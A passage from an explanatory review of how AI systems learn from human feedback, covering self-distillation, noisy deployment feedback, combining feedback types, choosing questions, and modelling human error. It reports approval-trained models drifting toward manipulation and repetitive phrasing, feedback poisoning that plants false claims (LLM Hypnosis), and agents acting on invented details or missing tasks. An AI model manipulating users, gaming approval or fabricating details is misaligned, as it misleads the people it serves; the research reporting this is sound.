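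The same method can adapt a model to one person. A simulated user preferred short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's behaviour soon reversed too. This adaptability is useful for a personal assistant, but in a shared model, one user's tastes could affect everyone's answers.

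### Updating only what the reply supports

SLIFT limits this risk by training two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged network. The first adapter, called the Generalist, learns from the Fix parts through self-distillation, which changes its default answers. A second term in its loss keeps it close to the original model in other respects.

The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Spec parts. It reads the request and the Generalist's draft, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a note on what to change. If it outputs APPLY, the Generalist revises the draft once. Null parts have no effect on either adapter.

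A 14-billion-parameter model trained on real conversations gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, while its knowledge score barely changed. When the researchers trained the Generalist on both the Fix and Spec parts instead of keeping them separate, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 67.6. When they trained the Specialist without any KEEP examples, the score fell to 57.6, well below the model's score before this training. The Specialist had probably learned to change answers that were already right.

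In the same paper, simulated users gave usable feedback in 97% of tasks, but real users did so in only 50%. Feedback counted as usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem, and was something the model could act on. Adjusting for the types of task hardly changed the gap. The model may therefore adapt much more slowly to a real person than it did to the one simulated user.

### The dispute over whether this feedback helps

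*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives the main evidence that such feedback is too noisy. In the study, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new versions of answers that had drawn complaints, some based on the complaint as well as the original request and others on the request alone. A reward model scored the answers informed by complaints higher only 48% of the time, even when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

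The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on both kinds of answer. With one model and one set of chats, using the complaints raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. But it lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

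Users often praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused, so training on praise could weaken the chatbot's safeguards.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that the feedback is useful but that the evaluation method hides its value. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise faulty answers with and without feedback. In 2,000 cases the researchers had planted the fault, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Another 1,000 cases came from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision addressed the feedback.

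They then picked the cases where only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and should have preferred the fixed one every time.

| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted faults | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Small, planted faults | 43% | 78% | 81% |
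| Large, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to recognise corrections it couldn't have made itself. When the large model acted as judge, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time on problems it could solve without feedback, and 72% on problems where it needed it. Its other verdicts included ties as well as preferences for the unfixed answer. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes of style, which seem to appeal to model judges.

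The results for real feedback are less reliable than they look. A human annotator checked 63 of the verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the feedback, and agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For planted faults it was 0.81. The verdicts on real feedback also determined which answers counted as fixed, so their weakness affects the last column too. The measure also favours revisions written with the feedback in view, since it is easier to deal with a complaint after reading it.

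The planted faults are stronger evidence, because the right answer was known and the judge still failed to choose it in 45% of the large model's cases. This casts doubt on the earlier negative results, which relied on a reward model and on GPT-4 as judge. But these experiments tested only revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, though they haven't tested this. Kleine Buening and colleagues' 1.1-point gain on IFEval is better evidence about training, because a program can check whether an answer followed the instructions.

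### When learning on the job decays

Small mistakes in reading feedback can build up when a model trains on its own work every day. Kongsilp (2026) studied this in *Learning through Discernment*, using simulated users and very small models (0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters). In the main experiments, a model handled 30 online shopping requests a day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

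When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score on test purchases rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near there for a year. When the model judged its own attempts and could see the shopper's words, its score peaked at 52 around day six, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to score the shoppers' reactions. One version scored politeness as success, giving the top score when a shopper who had received nothing wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" Three of five runs collapsed after learning from such messages on the first night.

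A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It misread only 1% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 16%. Four of its five runs were close to the true-outcome runs after two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, nearly all of them real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

Even a perfect reading of users' replies can't reveal whether the agent succeeded if the users don't know. In a customer-service test, the result was in a database that the customer couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after failed tasks, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It still fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes, perhaps because three quarters of those involved airline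 bookings.

A larger model would be less fragile than these figures suggest. The shopping agent mainly learned to complete a purchase at all, and when it collapsed, it stopped buying. But the same problem could affect the summary assistant, because a teacher who hasn't read the original document may thank it for a fluent summary that contains a false figure.

### Learning from what users do

Developers can also use behaviour, such as whether the user replies and at what length. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested this with 3.1 million messages from users of BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot. They trained a classifier to predict users' reactions to a reply, had the chatbot write 20 possible replies, and picked the one with the best predicted reaction.

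| Reaction the chatbot aimed for | Lead over the original in human comparisons | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least five words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Aiming to keep the conversation going made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, possibly because an annoyed user is more likely to reply. Aiming for long replies also made it less friendly, though people preferred its messages overall. Aiming for joy made it friendlier.

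Positive reactions can also mislead a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", which often appeared in messages that users had loved. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Giving the reactions less weight avoided the repetitive goodbyes. Training a model to win approval can also lead it to manipulate users, which is a more serious failure.

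An abandoned chat is especially hard to interpret. Pang and colleagues count leaving as a sign of a bad reply, but a teacher who gets a perfect summary has no reason to write again. RESPECT leaves out the last move of each game because no reaction follows it, and Kongsilp's later reader treats it as unclear when a user leaves without comment.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the way people read chatbots' answers helps predict which ones they prefer. They recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers who questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics. A model given only the text of two answers correctly predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, especially with long answers that people had to scroll through.

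The 64% figure is probably a little high, because the researchers used all their data, including the examples they later tested on, to choose the most useful measurements. Even at 64%, a single prediction doesn't mean much. Mouse data could still be valuable in bulk, since a website can collect it from everyone.

### Consent and false feedback

People who rephrase a question or move a mouse may not know that they are giving feedback, unlike people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Chang and colleagues recorded their participants with consent. Kleine Buening and colleagues used real conversations from people who had received free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs. A company that trains on its customers' chats needs a comparable agreement, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how developers use such data. Kongsilp studies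 small models because they could learn on the user's own device, so the conversations would never have to leave it.

Some users will also give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary user's votes can plant false claims in a model that everyone then uses. Self-distillation has no built-in protection against this, because it doesn't distinguish sincere corrections from malicious ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt in which the model rereads its answer, so that it could discount feedback that pushes it towards harm.

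## Combining kinds of feedback and choosing the next question

Teachers rarely give only one kind of feedback. They might choose between two summaries, say "make it short" about a third, and stop the agent halfway through a fourth. To learn from all of these, the agent has to express them in common terms. Doing so also lets it work out what to ask next.

### One recipe for every signal

Jeon and colleagues treat each signal as a choice the teacher made because of what they want, and call this reward-rational choice. The agent lists the options the teacher could have chosen and grounds each one in agent behaviour. It then applies noisily rational choice and Bayes' rule, just as it would for a click on summary A. Only the options and their groundings differ between signals:

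| Signal | What the teacher could have chosen | What each option refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either output | That output |
| Correction | Any push on the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit that push |
| Sentence | Anything the teacher might have said | All behaviour that fits the words, each case equally likely |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or finishing the plan |

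The value of a sentence is the average value of the behaviours that fit it. Suppose a teacher can tell the assistant either "make it short", which fits summaries B and C, or "get it right", which fits A and B. One teacher gives accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, so "make it short" has a value of 1.5 and "get it right" has a value of 2.75. Another teacher swaps the weights, so the values are 2.5 and 2.25. With β = 1, the first teacher says "make it short" 22% of the time and the second says it 56% of the time. An assistant that starts at even odds and is told "make it short" should therefore assign a 72% probability to brevity mattering more.

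The sentences a person could have said but didn't are also evidence of what they want. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The recipe captures this because it compares the sentence with the alternatives. It also lets us read a thumbs-down as a sign that the teacher expected something better. On that reading, the thumbs-down refers to the behaviour they expected, which fits the evidence behind COACH.

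Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the same choice formula throughout. If the agent knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the noisily rational model adds the fewest further assumptions. That makes it a sensible default, but doesn't show that people really choose this way.

### Adding up the evidence

To combine several signals, the agent multiplies their probabilities:

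P(r | all signals) ∝ P(r) × P(signal 1 | r) × P(signal 2 | r) × …

Here r is a candidate reward function, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. The "accuracy-first" teacher has weights of 3 and 1, and the "brevity-first" teacher has weights of 1 and 3. The assistant starts out considering the two equally likely, and β = 1. The teacher picks A over B, then presses stop as the assistant begins to write C. Writing nothing is worth 1 to either teacher, while C is worth 0.5 to the accuracy-first teacher and 1.5 to the brevity-first one.

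| Signal | Probability if accuracy-first | Probability if brevity-first | Belief in accuracy-first afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Stops the assistant writing C | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The press adds little because a brevity-first teacher might well have pressed the switch too.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the reward function, one signal doesn't affect the chance of another. This can fail when teachers choose which kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot heading towards lava, with a person who could either correct its path or switch it off. When every possible correction still led through lava, choosing to switch the robot off was extra evidence that lava was bad, while choosing to correct its path was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

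When a robot took into account which kind of feedback a simulated person chose to give, it learned better rewards if the person chose sensibly but was badly misled if the person chose at random. This is a real risk with ordinary users. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed didn't know they could correct a chatbot, so their failure to correct it would not be evidence of what they wanted.

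### Why each signal needs its own β

If the assistant assumes β = 0.2 instead of 1, the choice of A over B raises its belief in the accuracy-first teacher to only 0.58. The right β can also differ between signals, since the same person may be good at picking the better of two videos but bad at steering a robot arm.

Leaving the off switch alone shows why this matters. Imagine that the teacher picks A over B and then lets the assistant finish C. Not pressing the switch is also a choice, and it favours the brevity-first teacher, who likes C better than nothing. With β = 1 for the comparison, the assistant's final belief depends on the β it assumes for the switch:

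| β for the off switch | Belief in accuracy-first after both signals |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.40 |

If the teacher was on the phone and never saw C, an assistant that assumes β = 5 gives their inattention more weight than a deliberate choice.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains why guessing β too high does more damage than guessing too low. When a teacher makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the agent nearly rules out that function. A β that is too low mostly slows learning, so a designer who can't measure β should guess low.

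The paper also shows how to measure β. The researchers give a person a known goal, observe how often they fall short of it, and choose the β that best explains their choices. In simulated grid worlds, 20 pieces of such feedback were enough to learn rewards about as well as with the true β. The researchers also tested the method on seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and made easy comparisons. Fitting β improved what the agent learned from the demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from the comparisons. Outside a laboratory, it is harder to give someone a known goal and be sure they are pursuing it. Also, no value of β can fully capture systematic errors such as constant optimism.

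### Averaging separate models or learning one reward function

A simpler way to combine signals is to train a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and average their predictions. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. For each environment, they simulated 10,000 examples of each of six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain situations are, and comparisons of such descriptions.

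Averaging the models matched the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but did no better than a typical single kind for a two-legged walker. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't solve the problem. Descriptions were generally the best single kind and worked well despite noise, but the simulation had made them unrealistically good. Each one gave the average true reward for a group of similar situations, which no real teacher could supply.

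Averaging has two weaknesses. Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so one model's scores might range from 0 to 5 and another's from 0 to 50, and the second would dominate the average. Each model also has to score situations its feedback doesn't cover, and the average includes those guesses.

The summary example shows a related problem with averaging beliefs. Starting from even odds, the assistant's belief in the accuracy-first teacher rises to 0.89 after the comparison alone, or to 0.62 after the press of the off switch alone. Averaging the two gives 0.76, which is lower than the comparison alone gives, even though both signals favor that teacher. Multiplying the evidence from the two signals gives 0.93.

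*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies this multiplication to neural networks. One network estimates the reward for each action and how uncertain that estimate is. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for the probability of that feedback given a reward. Training adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying them, so the developer doesn't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

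Baur and colleagues used simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Their scores are averages over ten runs, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what an agent achieves when trained on the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations alone | Separate models averaged | One reward function from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with few rewards | 95.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
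| Grid with a cliff | 80.4 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 46.5 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 115.7 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Learning one reward function from every kind of feedback combined gave scores of at least 93.5 on all six tasks in the study, while each kind used alone scored below 50 on at least one. But demonstrations alone did better at landing the spacecraft.

The combined method also had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of examples, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind of feedback on tasks with continuous movement. On the grids, one well-chosen kind often did better than a combination. A designer with a small budget may get better results by finding the most useful kind for the task than by collecting a little of everything.

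Combining signals did help when one of them was unreliable. The researchers corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without adjusting the model to account for it. On the first two grids in the table, the combined method kept at least 90% of its score when the bad feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops. Bad demonstrations cut its score to 38% of normal on one grid and 50% on the other. The model had assumed a more reliable demonstrator than the real one, so this is another case of harm from overestimating β. Joint inference uses a signal well only if the agent has a reasonable estimate of how reliable that signal is.

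### Which question to ask next

An agent that knows what it is unsure about can choose its questions. The usual measure of a good question is expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward function, on average. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r) over the candidate reward functions

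H measures uncertainty in bits. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first H is how unsure the agent is about what the teacher will say, and the second is how unsure the teacher would be when answering.

Suppose the assistant considers the two teachers equally likely and asks "A or B?", with β = 1. The accuracy-first teacher picks A 62% of the time and the brevity-first teacher 8%, so the assistant expects A 35% of the time, and its uncertainty about the answer is 0.93 bits. If it knew which teacher was answering, its uncertainty would be 0.96 bits for the accuracy-first teacher and 0.39 bits for the brevity-first one, or 0.67 bits on average. The expected gain from asking is the difference, 0.26 bits.

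The table compares this question with three others. A new summary, D, is as short as B but completely inaccurate, so it is worth 1 to the accuracy-first teacher and 3 to the brevity-first one.

| Question | Agent's uncertainty | Teacher's uncertainty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or an exact copy of A? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A or B? | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| B or C? | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| A or D? | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

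"B or C?" is easy to answer but useless, because both teachers prefer B by the same amount. "A or D?" is the best question because either teacher would find it fairly easy, and the two would usually give opposite answers.

An older method, volume removal, chooses questions to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. In practice it favours questions whose answers the agent expects to split evenly, whether or not the teacher can answer them. It therefore rates "A or an exact copy of A?" as highly as "A or D?". Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the method's top score. The method has worked only because the search for a question usually ends on one whose options differ. Those options can still be too similar to make a useful question, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

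Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in driving and throwing simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. In all three tasks, people found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. So an agent can ask easier questions without learning less. A question that a person can't answer may seem informative because the agent can't predict the answer, but it isn't.

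The agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain, and prove that the agent should stop when even the best question's penalty is larger than its gain. If the penalty for taking up the teacher's time is 0.25 bits per question, the assistant should ask "A or D?" once and then start writing, because whatever the answer, the best question left in the table would gain only 0.21 bits. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgement, since people don't normally value their time in bits.

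An agent can also use information gain to choose between kinds of feedback. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were best at the start, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the simulated person was erratic, even with the same β for both. An erratic demonstrator may pick any of a huge number of trajectories, many of which reveal little, whereas the agent can choose two informative options for the person to compare.

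A wrong β can therefore make the agent ask for the wrong kind of feedback as well as misread the answer. In the study of seven people, fitting β helped most when the agent was choosing between demonstrations and comparisons. These calculations left out the teacher's time, and demonstrations can take much longer to give than comparisons.

### Asking in words

Comparisons limit the agent to questions about particular outputs, but a language model can ask about anything, including what the teacher wants the summary for. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 question each person for up to five minutes, either with open-ended questions, with yes-or-no questions, or by inventing borderline cases for the person to judge. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

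The study had 388 participants and covered which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a short description of their preferences instead of answering questions. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than these descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the study was too small to show a significant difference for stealing bread. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

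Questions may help because people don't always know their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". On this task, GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions with the written descriptions than with no information. Similarly, a teacher who asks for short summaries may not think of contracts as an exception until the assistant asks about one.

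GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions, but it didn't calculate how informative they were. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies expected information gain to language models. One of the main difficulties is that the calculation has to match the model's actual uncertainty after it receives an answer. Otherwise, a question can score well even though the model's beliefs barely change when the user replies.

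### When to ask at all

An informative question isn't always worth asking. If the assistant can write a short, completely accurate summary, that summary is worth 4 to both the accuracy-first and the brevity-first teacher. Asking "A or D?" would still provide 0.47 bits of information, but the answer wouldn't change what the assistant writes. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) says that an agent should ask when the answer would meaningfully change its decision.

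Language models more often make the opposite mistake and don't ask when they should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge whether it is ambiguous, but otherwise rarely ask what the user meant. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask. The paper recommends training that rewards clarifying questions and admissions of uncertainty as well as accurate answers. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which ten models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations, and agents made up missing details for the tools they were using.

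*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) used a more extreme test, replacing the agent's task with "xxxx" while leaving the rest of its history in place and allowing it to ask for the missing information. GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a science game and 94.6% in an online shop. Some of this may have been reasonable, because earlier steps sometimes gave clues about what to do next. But in some responses, the agent noted that the task was missing and acted anyway.

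Asking a question doesn't help if the question is bad. *ClarEval* (2026) identifies three common failures in coding agents. The first is to silently pick an interpretation, such as taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting every row with a gap. The second is to ask something too vague to help, such as "Can you provide more details?" The third is to proceed on an invented condition, such as that the data are already sorted.

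Two recent training methods use ideas close to information gain. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives each question a reward based on the user's reply:

reward = log(P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) / P(correct answer | conversation without it))

A separate, fixed model supplies these probabilities. If the reply makes the correct answer four times as likely, the reward for the question is log 4. If the reply doesn't help, the reward is zero. Another part of the reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model asked a question. The model gets no bonus just for not asking when a request is clear.

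*When to Ask, When to Answer* keeps the language model fixed and trains a small add-on to decide whether to ask a question. The task is to work out which object a user means, and a question is useful if its answer rules out some of the possible objects. The add-on was better than two standard reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, at asking the right number of questions.

Both methods train against a correct answer, such as a figure in a table or the object the user had in mind. A teacher's taste in summaries has no correct answer, so a developer would have to judge the questions another way, such as by how much the teacher still edits the summary afterwards.

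## Allowing for teachers' mistakes and limited knowledge

Choosing good questions doesn't help if the agent misreads the answers. Most of the methods so far assume noisily rational choice, in which mistakes are random and cancel out over many answers. But people's mistakes are often biased in one direction. If the agent treats these mistakes as random, more data makes it more confident in a wrong conclusion.

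### A teacher who gets tired

Suppose the assistant writes two completely accurate summaries, one short (brevity 1) and one long (brevity 0). The teacher gives brevity a weight of 1, so with β = 1 they pick the short one 73% of the time when they are rested. When they are tired, they always pick the long one because it looks more thorough. They are tired for half of the comparisons, so overall they pick the long summary 63% of the time.

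The assistant does not account for the teacher's tiredness. It starts by assigning equal probability to the real teacher and an imaginary one who likes length (a brevity weight of −1). The table shows the probability it assigns to the imaginary teacher after a typical run of answers. The last column shows the result if the teacher chose at random when tired.

| Comparisons | Tired teacher picks the longer summary | Tired teacher picks at random |
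|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A teacher's random choices slow the assistant's learning but still lead it to the right answer, whereas a habit of favouring length makes it just as confident in the wrong one.

Even if the teacher is tired for only a fifth of the comparisons, they pick the short summary 58% of the time, and the assistant settles on a brevity weight of 0.34. If its accuracy weight is right, it will value summary A at 3 and a much shorter summary, with accuracy 0.9 and brevity 0.8, at 2.97. It will therefore send A, although the teacher values the shorter one at 3.5, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct the error.

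The assistant could allow for the habit if it knew about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that some biases make a person's wants easier to infer, as long as the agent knows which bias the person has. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, one simulated person was short-sighted and headed for the only reward they could see. An agent that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that this reward was nearly as good as the one the person had missed, or better.

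### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't learn both people's habits and their wants from their behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever process turns wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The agent sees only the result, p(R), and many pairs give the same result. If the teacher always picks summary A over B, for example, any of these descriptions would fit:

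| What the teacher wants | How the teacher chooses |
|---|---|
| Accuracy more than brevity | Picks the summary they like more |
| Brevity more than accuracy | Picks the summary they like less |
| Nothing in particular | Picks A whatever they want |
| To pick A, for its own sake | Picks the summary they like more |

The planner in the third row ignores what the teacher wants, so it fits every possible reward function, and the teacher's behaviour can't rule any of them out. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the agent then does, it falls short under some reward function by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

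Most of these descriptions are absurd, and it is tempting to think that a preference for simple explanations would eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue as follows:

1. A short program can turn any pair into the behaviour it explains, by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
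2. The absurd pairs contain little more than the behaviour. "Wants nothing and does this" is a copy of the behaviour plus a few symbols, so it is among the simplest explanations.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and also takes only a few symbols. Wanting something and choosing well is therefore about as simple as wanting the opposite and choosing badly.
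4. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true explanation would have to include such differences.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. But the third step alone means that simplicity wouldn't help the agent tell what the teacher wants from the exact opposite, even if the agent could dismiss the absurd explanations.

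### Adding modest assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An agent could start from similar assumptions, such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether this is enough. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the agent knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

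These tests used simulated people who moved around small grids and were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network learned to imitate how they planned. When the agent had the rewards for some tasks, the network first learned the person's planning from those tasks. The agent then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour in the other tasks.

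Learning a person's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, the network was worse at planning than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people worked better, even when the agent was given some of the rewards. So modest assumptions avoid the problem in the impossibility proof, but the agent couldn't make good use of them in these tests. Better networks might reduce this harm.

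A designer can apply the assumption of known rewards to the tired teacher without a neural network. The two could agree in advance which summary is better in a few pairs, and the designer could then mix those pairs into the session. If the teacher mostly got them right in the first hour but picked the longer summary in the second, the designer would know to discard or reinterpret the later answers.

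### How wrong the model can be

No model of people will ever be exact, so it matters which errors an agent can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for agents that learn from unlimited demonstrations. The table gives their results for an agent that assumes people are noisily rational.

| What the agent gets wrong | Will it still learn which behaviour is best? |
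|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes, and it will rank all other policies correctly |
| The pattern of mistakes, but the best action is still the most common | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, and the best action is not the most common | Not guaranteed |
| How much the person discounts future rewards | Not guaranteed |
| What the person's actions lead to | Not guaranteed |

An agent that assumes people never make mistakes has no tolerance for any of these errors.

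In the first row, a wrong β is harmless because, with unlimited data from one source, it only stretches or shrinks the learned reward function, which doesn't change the best behaviour. Overestimating β did harm in earlier examples because the scale matters when there are only a few answers, or several signals to weigh against each other. The second and third rows apply to the tired teacher. The teacher still chooses the short summary more often until they are tired for about 32% of the comparisons, and beyond that the assistant learns that they like length.

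A small error in the discount factor can cause a very large error in the reward function, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. For example, a reward function might give 990 points for entering a room and take away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. They then have no effect on behaviour, so an agent that assumes 0.99 can't tell whether they are part of what the person wants. At 0.98, the same visit is worth 10 points, which may be more than everything else in the task. Any difference between the discount factors, however small, will matter if the reward and penalty are large enough.

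These worst cases show that such reward functions exist, but not that anybody has one. An agent that could rule out strange rewards in advance might avoid the problem. Comparing two finished summaries involves no discounting or sequence of actions, so the last two rows mainly apply to agents that learn from demonstrations and other behaviour over time. The problem is practical for those agents because studies give widely varying estimates of how people discount the future.

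*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the agent assumes, but whose reward function is very different from the one the agent infers. The proof constructs this person by changing how likely they are to take exactly the actions in the data, and such a specific mismatch is unlikely to arise by accident.

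The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never make them switch to vanilla. In that case,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

where c is a constant that depends on how sharply the person's choices respond to the reward. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion.

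Hong and colleagues tested this with a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The agent had to infer where they were trying to land. As its model of the players improved, so did its estimate of the landing site, with no sign of small modelling errors causing disasters. The test was favourable because the agent had only one number to infer, and the "real" player was a policy trained to copy all ten people, so the best model matched it exactly.

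Skalse and Abate object that the squared error is a poor measure of whether a reward function is safe to use. Two reward functions with tiny values can be very close by this measure and still reward opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate also point out that nobody has established how often the log-concavity condition holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task where it fails. Better models of people probably help in ordinary cases, but there is no general guarantee.

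### What a better model would include

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the noisily rational model leaves out three features of human feedback. Feedback depends on the person, because an expert can give demonstrations that a novice can't. It depends on context, since a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does. It also changes over time as people learn or, like the tired teacher, lose energy or motivation. A single fixed β can't represent these variations.

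Their position paper presents no new data, and they admit that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. They also discuss B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated teachers who make errors, skip some comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last. They consider it a step forward but criticise its designers for not basing those habits on human data.

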